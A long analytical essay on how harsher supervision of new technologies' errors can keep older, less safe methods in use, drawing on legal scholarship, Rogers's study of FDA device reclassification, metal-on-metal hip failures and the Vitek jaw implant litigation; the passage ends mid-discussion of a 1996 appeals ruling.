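# When Strict Supervision of Errors Keeps Older, Less Safe Systems in Use

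## How strict supervision can keep an older method in use

A new tool in medicine, finance or transport usually replaces an older device, a procedure, or a person who did the job by hand. Both the new tool and what it replaces make mistakes, but regulators, courts and the public often react more harshly to the new mistakes than to the familiar ones. If the difference is large enough, a hospital, bank or car company may be better off keeping the older method even though it harms more people. Lawyers and economists have argued for more than forty years about how often this happens and when the harsher treatment is right.

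Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argued in *Torts and Innovation* that American courts discourage better methods in medicine by measuring a defendant's conduct against custom. In their hypothetical example, a physician named Jane invents a new way of stabilising the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method leaves 2% of patients with permanent damage to the spine. The customary treatment costs the same and injures 5%, so Jane's method would spare 30 people in every 1,000. But a doctor who follows custom can cite it as a defence and may win every malpractice case, while a doctor who adopts Jane's method may have to compensate every patient it fails. A doctor who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore keep using the customary treatment, even though it injures more patients.

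The customary treatment here is the old method, meaning the device, procedure or human practice already in use that the new tool would replace. Its 5% injury rate is the baseline, which is the measured rate of harm under the old method for the same task and conditions. The new tool is judged against this baseline. Entrenchment is the continued use of a worse old method because of how authorities supervise the new one, and not because of the new one's cost or quality. If Jane's method cost ten times as much, hospitals might turn it down for that reason alone, which would not be entrenchment because the courts would not have caused it.

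Supervisors can err by approving a tool that turns out to do more harm than the old method, or by refusing or withdrawing one that would have done less. Patients or passengers hurt by a wrongly approved tool can name it, but when a safer tool is wrongly kept out, the old method injures people in the usual way, and most of them never learn that anything better existed.

### Where the strictness comes in

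One form of strict supervision is entry review, a check that a product must pass before a firm may sell or use it, such as the licence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for a new drug. Another is an after-the-event sanction, which is a fine, suspension, lawsuit or prosecution that follows an error.

A supervisor's sanctions affect a firm differently from liability in court. A supervisor can suspend a whole fleet or product line overnight because of one incident. A court usually awards money to particular plaintiffs, often years later. In a negligence case, it looks mainly at the care the defendant took on one occasion, so a firm can lose even if its tool has an excellent average record.

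### Huber's argument about old and new risks

In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer then clerking at the US Supreme Court, gave an early and forceful account of how entry review favours what is already in use. He began with a distinction in American safety statutes between old and new hazards. For old hazards, such as cars or burning coal, Congress told agencies to set standards. A business carried on as before until the agency ordered a change, and the agency needed evidence to justify the order. For new hazards, such as food additives or nuclear plants, Congress required screening, so the applicant had to ask permission first and prove that the product was acceptable. Congress drew a similar line between older and newer medical devices in 1976.

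This argument depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. In the benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court held that the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten a limit. Employers did not have to show that their workplaces were safe. The FDA, by contrast, could turn down a new food additive just because it did not know whether the additive was safe. Screening therefore admits only products shown to be acceptably safe, while standards remove only those shown to be unacceptably dangerous. Many products have been shown to be neither, so an old product stays on sale while a new one with the same risk is kept off the market.

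Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence and the delay. In Huber's example, a pesticide needs $20 million of tests but its maker expects to earn only $19 million from it, so the maker never submits it, however safe it is. Old hazards were also treated more leniently on cost. In 1981 the Supreme Court approved a cotton-dust standard that, by OSHA's own estimate, would leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease, because anything stricter would have cost the industry too much. The nuclear regulator had no similar duty to consider the cost of refusing a licence.

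Huber gives a political explanation for why legislators tolerate this. When an agency restricts an old product, its makers and customers know what they are losing and complain. If the agency instead refuses a new product, the manufacturer avoids the field and consumers lose a benefit, but "they don't know it".

Finally, many statutes barred the agency from comparing a new product with the one it would replace. The FDA could not approve the sweetener aspartame on the ground that it was safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act. The FDA also banned drink bottles made from the plastic acrylonitrile because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It could not legally compare them with glass bottles, which had been exploding and injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year. An agency that may not consider the existing risk cannot tell when it has wrongly refused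 a safer product. Huber proposed that one agency should regulate all the products that can substitute for one another, using the old risk as the benchmark.

The account of the procedures is persuasive, but the conclusion that they make life more dangerous also depends on new products being "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. Huber supports this premise with examples but no count. The bottle example is weaker than it looks because, by Huber's own account, plastic bottles did replace glass. The ban on one plastic shows that the agency could not ask the right question, but not that anyone went back to exploding glass bottles.

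Huber's view of the courts also changed. In 1983 he thought lawsuits were slow and erratic but had one large advantage. Because a plaintiff must prove actual harm, the court judges a product once its usefulness is known. Within two years he was arguing that judges and juries were themselves biased against new technology and should defer to expert agencies. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) accepted that aversion to new risks can leave people worse off, but they doubted that deferring to agencies was the remedy. They argued that courts might manage risk better than the critics supposed, that agencies might do it worse, and that nobody had compared the two carefully enough to justify a large transfer of power from courts to agencies.

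### The adoption threshold

A little arithmetic shows when unequal treatment is enough to produce entrenchment. Take a firm that weighs only penalties. It adopts the new tool when

new error rate × new penalty < old error rate × old penalty

or, after dividing both sides by the new penalty, when

new error rate < old error rate × (old penalty ÷ new penalty).

As an invented example, suppose the old method makes 10 errors in every 1,000 tasks and each error costs the firm 1 unit. The new tool makes 4 errors, but each costs 5 units.

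| | Errors per 1,000 tasks | Penalty per error | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| New tool | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| New tool, improved | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| New tool, equal penalty | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The firm faces a penalty of 20 units with the new tool and 10 with the old method, so it keeps the old method, which makes two and a half times as many errors. It switches only when the new tool's error rate falls below 2. A tool with an error rate between 2 and 10 would reduce harm, but the firm won't adopt it. Jane's case is the extreme one. If doctors who follow custom never pay anything, the old penalty and the threshold are both zero, so a new method has to be perfect.

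Severity alone does not cause this. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, describe a firm that chooses how hard to work on a new technology, N, when it already has an old one, O. Each technology brings an expected profit b and a probability r of injuring someone, and an injury costs the firm H on average. The cost H includes the chance that anyone sues, along with staff time and damage to reputation. The firm's best level of effort works out as

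b(N) − b(O) + [r(O) − r(N)] × H.

If the new technology is safer, the bracket is positive, and a larger H gives the firm a stronger incentive to adopt it. Heavy liability that falls equally on both technologies therefore pushes firms toward the safer one. Entrenchment occurs only if H differs between the technologies. With different values of H, the invented figures put the new tool at a disadvantage of 10 units per 1,000 tasks, so the firm will adopt it only if it earns more than that in extra profit.

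There is some evidence that liability can encourage innovation. In the research that Galasso and Luo review, medical-device patents fell by about 15% in US states that capped certain malpractice damages, with the largest falls in fields where malpractice claims were most likely. They interpret this as a sign that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less need of devices that prevent mishaps. The most important patents did not decline, so the 15% figure may overstate the loss to patients. An older study of large US manufacturers in the early 1980s found that firms with higher liability costs spent more on research, until those costs became very high.

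A legislature can remove this obstacle by raising the penalty for the old method to 5, which makes its total penalty 50 against the new tool's 20, or by lowering the penalty for the new tool to 1. It can lower the penalty through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a person or firm from a penalty if stated conditions are met. Most such proposals try to cover only honest errors, meaning mistakes that someone makes while taking reasonable care, discloses promptly, and has not made before through a known fault left uncorrected. A safe harbour need not end accountability, which is the duty to disclose an error, explain it, correct it, compensate those harmed and accept punishment where it is deserved. For example, a firm that is protected from a fine can still owe a victim full compensation.

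The threshold depends on assumptions that real cases will not fully meet. One is that all errors are equally severe. If each of the new tool's 4 errors did five times the damage of an old one, together they would do as much harm as 20 old errors, compared with the old method's 10. The fivefold penalty would then be exactly proportionate, and the firm would be right to keep the old method. The other assumptions are that the firm knows both error rates, that switching costs nothing, and that penalties add up one error at a time. Suspensions don't add up that way, because one crash can end the business, and a lower average error rate doesn't rule that out.

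Whether new tools face the higher penalty is an open question that surveys only partly answer. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes, however difficult the situation. *Humans, machines, and double standards* (2023) found that people generally judged a human driver's actions in accident dilemmas as more permissible than an autonomous vehicle's. But Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, point out that the result depends on the comparison. In one earlier experiment, where a human and an automated driver shared a car and both erred, people blamed the automated driver less.

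Jurors can also blame an AI system without making its deployer pay for that share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, and 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told them that a system cannot legally bear fault. In 27% to 73% of those jurors' records, depending on the method of counting, part of the blame moved to the victim or to the person using the system.

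Lawyers disagree about the penalty too. Henderson (2016), in *Torts v. Technology*, argued that American liability law gives innovators considerable freedom because the negligence standard permits reasonable trade-offs between risk and benefit, and firms can avoid liability for dangers nobody could have known about. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothetical case in which Jane pays for every failure. Only records of who sued and who paid can show how closely real doctors' situations resemble hers.

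### Reasons to be stricter with a new tool

A new tool's error rate is an estimate, and it is least reliable for the failures that matter most. If a tool runs 1,000 times without a catastrophe, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the true catastrophe rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe. The old method has usually been used that many times, and its rare disasters are already on record.

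A program used everywhere can also repeat one fault everywhere. If 10,000 clinicians each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious error on a given day, they make about 10 errors a day between them and seldom more than 20. If one program replaces them and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of a fault that injures every patient at once, the average is still 10 a day, but years without injuries are followed by 10,000 injuries in a single day. No hospital system could treat that many, and few firms could pay for them. Gillette and Krier discuss hazards like this as "public risks", which are mass-produced, widely spread and largely outside the control of the people who bear them.

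A supervisor may also gain by waiting, since it can approve a tool next year that it refused this year but cannot undo a death. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a 2003 critique of the "better safe than sorry" rule, grants that precaution can be sensible insurance against a small chance of disaster. But he objects that refusal carries its own risks, which people overlook because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and fear unfamiliar dangers more than larger familiar ones. In the invented example, a year's delay means 6,000 extra errors over a million tasks. A supervisor also learns little by waiting unless somebody is using the tool on a limited scale in the meantime.

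These are good reasons for trials, gradual release and compulsory reporting, but weaker reasons for a higher fine on each ordinary error. A firm whose fault injures 10,000 people already faces 10,000 penalties at the normal rate, which is enough of a deterrent if it can pay them. A start-up may be unable to pay, so a supervisor has a case for requiring it to carry insurance or limiting the size of its fleet before anything goes wrong.

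### The claim that regulators act too late

The legal scholar Matthew Wansley argued in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that American agencies usually make the opposite mistake, leaving new technologies alone for too long. To issue a rule, an agency must answer the objections of the firms affected, estimate costs and benefits, and defend its reasoning in court. With a new technology it rarely has the facts to do this, so it waits. Meanwhile the young industry finds customers, hires workers and lobbyists, and becomes strong enough to block the rule that the evidence eventually supports. Wansley also calls this "entrenchment", but he is describing the new industry rather than an older method.

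Electronic cigarettes are Wansley's best example. While the FDA gathered information, large tobacco companies entered the business through acquisitions. The agency then faced some of the most experienced lobbyists in Washington, where earlier it might have faced only scattered small firms. Wansley admits that his general claim cannot be proved in the abstract and rests on cases, chiefly e-cigarettes and fracking. He offers only suggestive evidence for autonomous vehicles.

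Huber and Wansley contradict each other less than they seem to, because a new technology's legal position depends heavily on which statute covers it. Huber described products that need a licence before sale. Wansley's technologies mostly needed none, so the agency carried the burden of proof and the new technology got the lenient treatment that Huber thought was reserved for old risks. Huber had already noted in 1983 that the government screened aircraft but only set standards for cars. When driverless cars appeared, the federal road-safety agency at first limited itself to research and voluntary guidelines.

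Wansley would let agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a risky technology while they run experiments with it, and then require them to either write a rule or lift the ban. Part of his reasoning should appeal to people who want new tools adopted. One vivid early crash, caused by the least careful firm in the industry, could turn the public against driverless cars even if they would save lives overall. Wansley calls this "reverse" entrenchment and argues for controls on testing to prevent it. On this view, some early strictness protects the better method from a much harsher reaction later. But a moratorium also keeps the new method out of use, so the old one goes on doing harm at its usual rate until the experiments end.

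### Four questions for the cases

Neither theory settles what happened to a particular device, bank or car. Four questions do most of the sorting.

1. Is the old method measurably worse on the same harm? This calls for a baseline from the same task and conditions. A comparison of city driving with all driving, or of minor errors with fatal ones, will not do.

2. Were the new tool's errors treated more severely? The penalty to compare is the expected one, so the chance of getting caught counts along with the size of the fine. A tool that logs every mistake can face the heavier burden under identical rules.

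3. Did that treatment keep the old method in use? Price, poor performance, a shortage of parts or plain customer distrust can have the same effect. Timing helps here: one would want to see firms hold back after a sanction, or move once it was lifted.

4. Was the punished error honest? A firm that withheld evidence or ignored a known fault has given its supervisor a reason for severity that has nothing to do with the tool being new, and the penalty may be deserved even if the tool was safer than what it replaced.

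## US medical devices after the government relaxed its review

Over the past few decades, the FDA has moved well over a hundred types of medical device into a lighter class of review, while leaving similar types in their original class. If strict review had been keeping products off the market, more of them should have appeared after the change. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers tested whether they did and whether injuries also rose.

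### Three classes and two routes to market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes. Class I covers the simplest, such as tongue depressors and reading glasses, and most of their makers just register with the FDA and follow general manufacturing rules. Class II includes electrocardiographs and powered bone drills, for which the FDA can add special controls such as patient registries. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, when the FDA lacks the evidence to rely on lighter controls.

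A Class III device normally needs premarket approval. Its maker must give the FDA evidence, usually including clinical data, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most Class II devices take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. In a survey that Rogers cites, 204 mostly young firms put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for a 510(k) clearance and $75 million for a premarket approval. The firms reported these figures themselves, and firms that want lighter regulation have a reason to overstate them.

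Far more products take the easier route, 510(k), than go through premarket approval. In *Medical Devices* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 11,935 clearances of Class I and II devices through 510(k) in the five fiscal years to 2007, or 90% of the submissions made by that route. The FDA granted 170 original premarket approvals in the same period.

### The 1976 dividing line

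Devices unlike anything on sale before 28 May 1976 go into Class III automatically, "regardless of the risks they pose", in the words of the FDA's *Reclassification* page. A new low-risk device therefore started out under the same rules as a new heart valve. Since 1997 a maker has been able to ask the FDA to put such a device in a lower class, but until 2012 the maker first had to file a 510(k) submission and have it rejected.

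Some older types of high-risk device stayed under a less strict review, known as 510(k), for decades. Congress meant all Class III devices to go through premarket approval eventually, but it let the types already on sale in 1976, and new products resembling them, use 510(k) until the FDA either required approval or moved them to a lower class. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for these decisions. GAO found that the FDA still cleared 228 Class III submissions, across 24 device types, through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. These were more likely than the Class I and II submissions to involve implants or life-sustaining equipment. According to GAO's follow-up, the FDA finished requiring approval for the old types or reclassifying them in December 2019, 43 years after the 1976 law.

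This fits Huber's account of old and new risks, except that new products could also get the easier terms if they looked enough like old ones. A maker with a new design therefore had good reason to present it as a small variation on a familiar one.

### How the study compared devices

Rogers collected the reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and linked them to FDA submissions, patents, insurance claims and injury reports. The FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. It moved a much larger group of simpler products, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998. The main analysis excludes reclassifications that manufacturers petitioned for. Patenting in the device types covered by those petitions jumped in the year of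 the announcement, which suggests that firms petitioned when they had something ready to sell.

The method is a difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the relaxed devices − change in the comparison devices.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general boom in medical patents. The FDA reclassified devices in different years, and a type relaxed in 1994 makes a poor comparison for one relaxed in 2002 because it may still be responding to its own change. Rogers therefore built a separate dataset for each reclassification, containing only the relaxed type and suitable comparison types, and then stacked the datasets to estimate one average effect.

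The answer depends on the choice of comparison devices, so the study uses three groups:

- Matched devices are the two never-reclassified types with the most similar record over the previous five years. Rogers prefers these.
- Similar devices treat the same kind of condition. Extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III, are the comparison for daily-wear ones.
- Later-relaxed devices are types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period, so the agency did eventually judge them fit for the same treatment.

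In the decade before reclassification, patents and submissions followed much the same trend in the relaxed types and their matched controls.

### More products and more firms

After a device type moved from Class III to Class II, firms filed 11.6 more patents a year in it than expected from the matched comparison group, a rise of about 140% on a base of 8.25. They also submitted three more devices a year to the FDA, a rise of about 315% on a base of just under one. Estimates using the other comparison groups were similar for submissions and larger for patents. Before the change, a typical device type had a firm making its first ever FDA submission about once every 14 years. The change added roughly two such firms every five years.

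Submissions rose by about 850% among firms with the least FDA experience and 50% among those with the most, as one would expect if the review itself had been the obstacle. Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller and less certain effects on patents, but prices for outpatient procedures using those devices fell by roughly 30%.

Submissions rose immediately, while patents rose gradually over several years. Rogers suggests that some firms already had finished products, or were selling them in Europe, but had not found them worth the cost of US premarket approval. Such products resemble the pesticide in Huber's example. The immediate rise in submissions is good evidence that strict entry review had kept products off the US market.

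The FDA kept daily-wear soft contact lenses under strict review for almost a decade after concluding that they were safe enough for lighter review, according to a 2023 ProMarket article by Rogers. Much of the evidence was in manufacturers' confidential approval files, which the agency could not use publicly. In 1994 it announced that it would move the lenses to Class II, where review is less strict.

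None of this shows that patients had been worse off with the older products, because Rogers counts new devices but does not compare each one with the device it replaced. A new lens may be more comfortable than an old one without causing fewer eye injuries. A direct comparison exists for digital mammography. According to Rogers's conference slides, the FDA's advisory panel cited a study in which digital machines did as well as film. If so, patients may have lost little accuracy during the years that digital machines spent in Class III.

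### What happened to injuries

Most of the evidence on safety comes from MAUDE, the FDA's database of reported device problems. The FDA warns against judging safety by counting these reports, because nobody verifies them, many events go unreported, and the number of people using each device is unknown. The table gives Rogers's estimates of the change in yearly reports per device type. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

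| Move and type of report | Yearly reports before | Change against matched devices | Change against similar devices | Change against later-relaxed devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III to II: life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | +0.89 | −0.61 |
| III to II: hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| III to II: deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| II to I: life-threatening events | 0.07 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −7.08* |
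| II to I: hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
| II to I: deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

Rogers concludes that severe events did not increase after devices moved from Class III to Class II. That holds for the combined count of serious events, where the rise is not statistically significant, but it understates the evidence that hospitalisations increased. In all three comparisons, hospitalisation reports rose by about three a year per device type, from a baseline of one every four years. The increase is statistically significant against the matched devices, Rogers's preferred comparison, and against all three under an alternative estimator in the study's appendix. In the ProMarket article, which used earlier estimates, Rogers said that hospitalisations had gone up.

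Reports can increase without devices becoming more dangerous, because when more products come onto the market, more patients use them and some of those patients end up in hospital. The right measure is harm per use, but Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 device types to procedures in the insurance data, too few to calculate it. Lighter review may therefore have made some of these devices more dangerous. Rogers's estimate of costs and benefits includes about one extra death a year per device type, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to 2.4.

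The falls after moves from Class II to I are less impressive than they look. The baseline for hospitalisation reports was 0.14 a year, so they cannot have dropped by 1.77. Reports must have risen for the comparison devices and risen by less, if at all, for the relaxed ones. In an invented example, if yearly reports rose from 0.1 to 0.5 for the relaxed devices and from 0.1 to 2.3 for the others, the method would show a fall of 1.8 even though both went up.

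In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Brookings Institution health economist Matthew Fiedler gave a likely reason for the surge in reports. Manufacturers' reports entered the database only in 1996, just as the FDA was moving a large batch of devices from Class II to I. If the new reports happened to be more common for the comparison devices, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to reclassification. Similar trends beforehand offer little reassurance, because there were hardly any reports to compare.

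Rogers addressed part of this in the December 2025 version of the study. The decline remained after the manufacturers' reports were removed, and it was somewhat stronger after adjusting for the number of procedures in the 15 device types where the data allowed it. The recall rate was eventually about half that of the comparison devices, but this gap appeared only about seven years after the change, and the recall records, which begin in 2000, don't cover any period before it. These checks make some real improvement likely, but the figures in the table are a poor guide to its size.

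### The FDA chose which devices to relax

The FDA chose which devices to move partly by their safety records. In 1996 it used an internal score based largely on past deaths and injuries, and in 1998 one of its conditions was that nobody had reported a death in recent years. For moves from Class III to II, it also had to find that lighter controls would be enough. Rogers accepts that the estimates therefore apply to the lower-risk devices within each class. Fiedler doubted that the Class III results would apply to the devices still in that class, because the devices that moved had such different profiles. For moves from Class II to I, Fiedler asked why the FDA had put the "matched" devices in a different class to begin with.

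The dollar value of the gains is uncertain too. Rogers estimates it from the rise in a company's share price when it wins a patent, counting only a fifth of that rise because most of the gain may come at rivals' expense. By this measure, the extra patents are worth about $32 million a year for each device type that moved from Class III to II, compared with $10.9 million for the extra deaths and hospital stays. Fiedler questioned whether a fifth was the right share and whether the estimate allowed for the cost of research. A patent's value to shareholders is also weak evidence of its value to patients.

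### Lawsuits in place of review

According to Rogers, the main reason devices could become safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them is that their makers lost a legal defence. When a patient sues over a badly designed device, the maker may argue that the FDA has already accepted the design and that federal law therefore overrides the claim. This regulatory-compliance defence is strongest for Class III devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. In the early 1990s, many courts gave similar protection to devices cleared through 510(k). The maker of a Class I device usually has no FDA clearance to cite.

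Moving a device from Class II to Class I therefore removed a check before sale but raised the expected cost of an injury afterwards. Moving a device from Class III to Class II left most of the defence in place during the years studied, which fits the weaker safety results for that change.

Rogers tested the explanation by comparing large and small firms. A small firm can avoid paying part of a large damages award by going bankrupt, so liability should deter it less. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, large firms became more than 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety. Small firms responded less, and serious events involving their devices also fell less.

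In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. Most had already lost the defence, so the move ended the review without changing the liability, and Rogers found no significant change in serious events or recalls. That supports the liability explanation, but it would also be expected if the earlier improvement came from the reporting change, since there was no similar change in 2015. The timing of the 1990s moves also weakens the liability explanation. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the defence for devices cleared through 510(k), so devices that stayed in Class II lost much of their protection at about the same time as those that moved to Class I. This leaves a smaller difference in liability to explain the improvement.

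Even so, the 2015 result is evidence about whether review was worthwhile. After the FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 kinds of fairly simple device, more new firms began patenting in those fields, and Rogers detected no increase in harm. Relying on lawsuits instead also has drawbacks, for example when liability drove away suppliers of implant materials.

### Older devices and known failures

Rogers's other explanation is the age of the device type. When a type is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and a trial before sale may uncover some of them. After decades of use, engineers and doctors know the common failures, and published standards can deal with them. Rogers compared the age of each device type with the change in its share of serious reports after reclassification. The share tended to rise for younger types and fall for older ones. The estimated change went from a rise to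 a fall at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II, and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to I. More than 80% of today's Class III types are over 30 years old, and Rogers regards many of them as candidates for lighter review.

That goes further than the data can support. The 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types, including some whose makers had petitioned for the change, and the 63-year figure depends on a relationship that is only weakly significant. The FDA may also have kept some old types in Class III because they are dangerous. The idea that experience lowers the value of a new trial is plausible, but it assumes that people have learned from the experience and that the new product is the same kind of thing as the old one.

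### Metal-on-metal hips

Neither assumption held for metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket. Surgeons hoped these implants would wear less and dislocate less often, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*, and the implants became popular in the 1990s, especially for young and active patients. But in some patients the surfaces shed fine metal particles, which could inflame the joint and enter the blood.

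These hips were in Class III, but their makers could use 510(k) because the type had been on sale before 1976. The FDA cleared the ASR hip that way in August 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) names two metal-on-metal hip systems and a set of heads and adapter sleeves as comparison products. A copy of a later filing, published by Innolitics, shows that the agency cleared the ASR XL, an extension of the line with larger heads, in July 2008. That clearance involved no clinical study.

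*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (RAPS, 2013), a news report from a society of regulatory specialists, summarises the finding that the chain began with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had long since been discontinued because patients so often needed a repeat operation. Each step in the chain could look small even though the chain started from products that had failed. The ASR XL also took features from different predecessors, and no earlier device had combined them.

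Joint registries, which record hip operations and any later repeats, exposed the problem. According to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry reported high failure rates in 2007 for a related DePuy implant, the ASR for hip resurfacing. It reported the same for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared it. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide the same year.

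The damage extended beyond one brand. According to a study in *The Lancet*, reported by RAPS, more than half a million Americans had metal-on-metal hips, which were more likely to fail than other kinds. The failure rate rose by about 2% for each extra millimetre of head size, and the researchers advised surgeons to stop implanting stemmed metal-on-metal hips.

This was a wrongful approval, since hospitals already had hip implants that failed far less often. A trial would have been a modest precaution, because with five-year failure rates of 13% and 3%, a little over 100 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main drawback would have been waiting five years for the answer. But Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a trial might have detected the problem sooner, because the Australian registry showed the high failure rate after nine months.

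The ASR case strongly supports requiring clinical evidence before implants can be sold. It gives less support for reviewing new devices more strictly than old ones, because the ASR got a lenient review by counting as an old type. DePuy chose which products to compare it with, and nobody had to compare it with the hips most surgeons were using. The lack of such a comparison allowed a more dangerous product onto the market, whereas Huber had blamed the lack of comparisons for keeping safer products off it.

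The hips also show the limits of Rogers's evidence. Metal-on-metal hips had existed as a type for more than 30 years by 2008, so a rule based on age alone would have treated them as ready for lighter review. The threat of lawsuits may make firms more careful on average, but it did not keep the ASR off the market. After *Lohr*, hip makers that used 510(k) could not count on the compliance defence, and the sums at stake were large. Stryker, another manufacturer, later paid about $1 billion to settle claims over its own hip implants.

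Averages can also miss rare disasters. If relaxing review led to a disaster in one device type out of 20, a sample of 12 types would have a 54% chance of containing no such case. Only 3 of the 12 types that moved from Class III to II were implants, which patients cannot simply stop using if they prove faulty.

### Retiring old comparison devices

The FDA had little power to reject comparisons to older devices that had failed. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept a comparison device unless it or a court had ordered that device off the market, RAPS reported. A device that its maker had withdrawn voluntarily still qualified, whatever the reason for the withdrawal.

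Long chains of comparison products are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, and one had 165. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites earlier research estimating that about 4.3% of devices rely on a comparison product that its maker had recalled.

The FDA has mostly dealt with the riskiest products one device type at a time. In May 2011 it ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to carry out follow-up studies, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes. In February 2016 it required premarket approval, because it saw too little evidence that lighter controls would make these hips safe. From that May, makers had to stop selling metal-on-metal total hips until they had approval.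 That year the FDA also moved mesh for vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse up to Class III. From 2013 to 2025 it moved 33 device types to a lower class and 10 to a higher one.

For devices that remain on the 510(k) route, the FDA has relied more on publicity and advice. In 2018 it considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with products more than ten years old. In 2023 it issued draft guidance advising makers to avoid comparison devices with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Such guidance is not binding, and it does not require a comparison with the treatment most patients currently receive. Comparisons of that kind, using registry data, revealed the problems with the ASR.

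## Lawsuits over jaw implants and the supply of implant materials

In the early 1990s, several large chemical companies stopped selling plastics and silicone to American makers of permanent implants because they feared that patients would sue them when another company's implant failed. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses this withdrawal to measure how such lawsuits affect the development of new implants. The fear began with a jaw implant made by Vitek, a Texas company.

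### Vitek's implant

Vitek's founder, Charles Homsy, had invented Proplast, a spongy material that tissue could grow into. Vitek made it from DuPont's Teflon resin in an eight-step process, moulded it to fit the jaw joint and covered one side with a thin Teflon film. The spongy side anchored the implant, and the film rubbed against the lower jaw.

The FDA let Vitek sell the implant in 1983. Accounts differ on how good the evidence was. Galasso and Luo write that expert panels had reviewed scientific reports and clinical trials. But according to *Woman's 35 years of pain*, an article on the dental news site DrBicuspid, Vitek had no animal or biomechanical studies and relied on a claim that the implant was substantially equivalent to silicone sheeting. Both accounts may be right, because the FDA's advisers had judged Proplast as a material, and such a review is weak evidence of how a film will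 wear in a moving joint.

By the late 1980s the film was breaking into particles, and patients were suffering pain and severe bone loss. DuPont refused further orders in November 1989, the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons in January 1990, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy that June. It still faced about 426 lawsuits, according to *In the Matter of Vitek, Inc* (1995), a Fifth Circuit appeals ruling on the bankruptcy. The FDA's *Recall of Jaw Implant* (1991) reported that about 26,000 implants had been distributed, though nobody knew how many were in patients.

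### The suits against DuPont

After Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued its supplier, DuPont. Galasso and Luo count 651 suits, involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon, so DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars at most from supplying the material. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on the bill that Congress passed that year, gives a figure of less than $100. At five cents per implant, the Teflon in the plaintiffs' own implants would have been worth roughly that much.

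DuPont had also written to the hospital where Homsy worked in 1967, warning that it did not make Teflon for medical use and that published studies had found that Teflon implants wore badly in load-bearing joints. Homsy replied that he knew the studies and that later research, including his own, had solved the problem. DuPont supplied the material after the hospital signed a disclaimer, and it sent Vitek a similar warning in 1977.

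These facts come from *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended about 280 of the suits without a trial. The court held that the supplier of a safe, general-purpose material is not responsible for a product it did not design. A supplier can be liable if its material is flawed, if it made the part specially for that product, or if it had some control over the design, but none of these applied to DuPont. One judge on the panel disagreed. Earlier rulings for DuPont had concerned the resin, which Vitek transformed, whereas the film had allegedly gone into patients' jaws unchanged.

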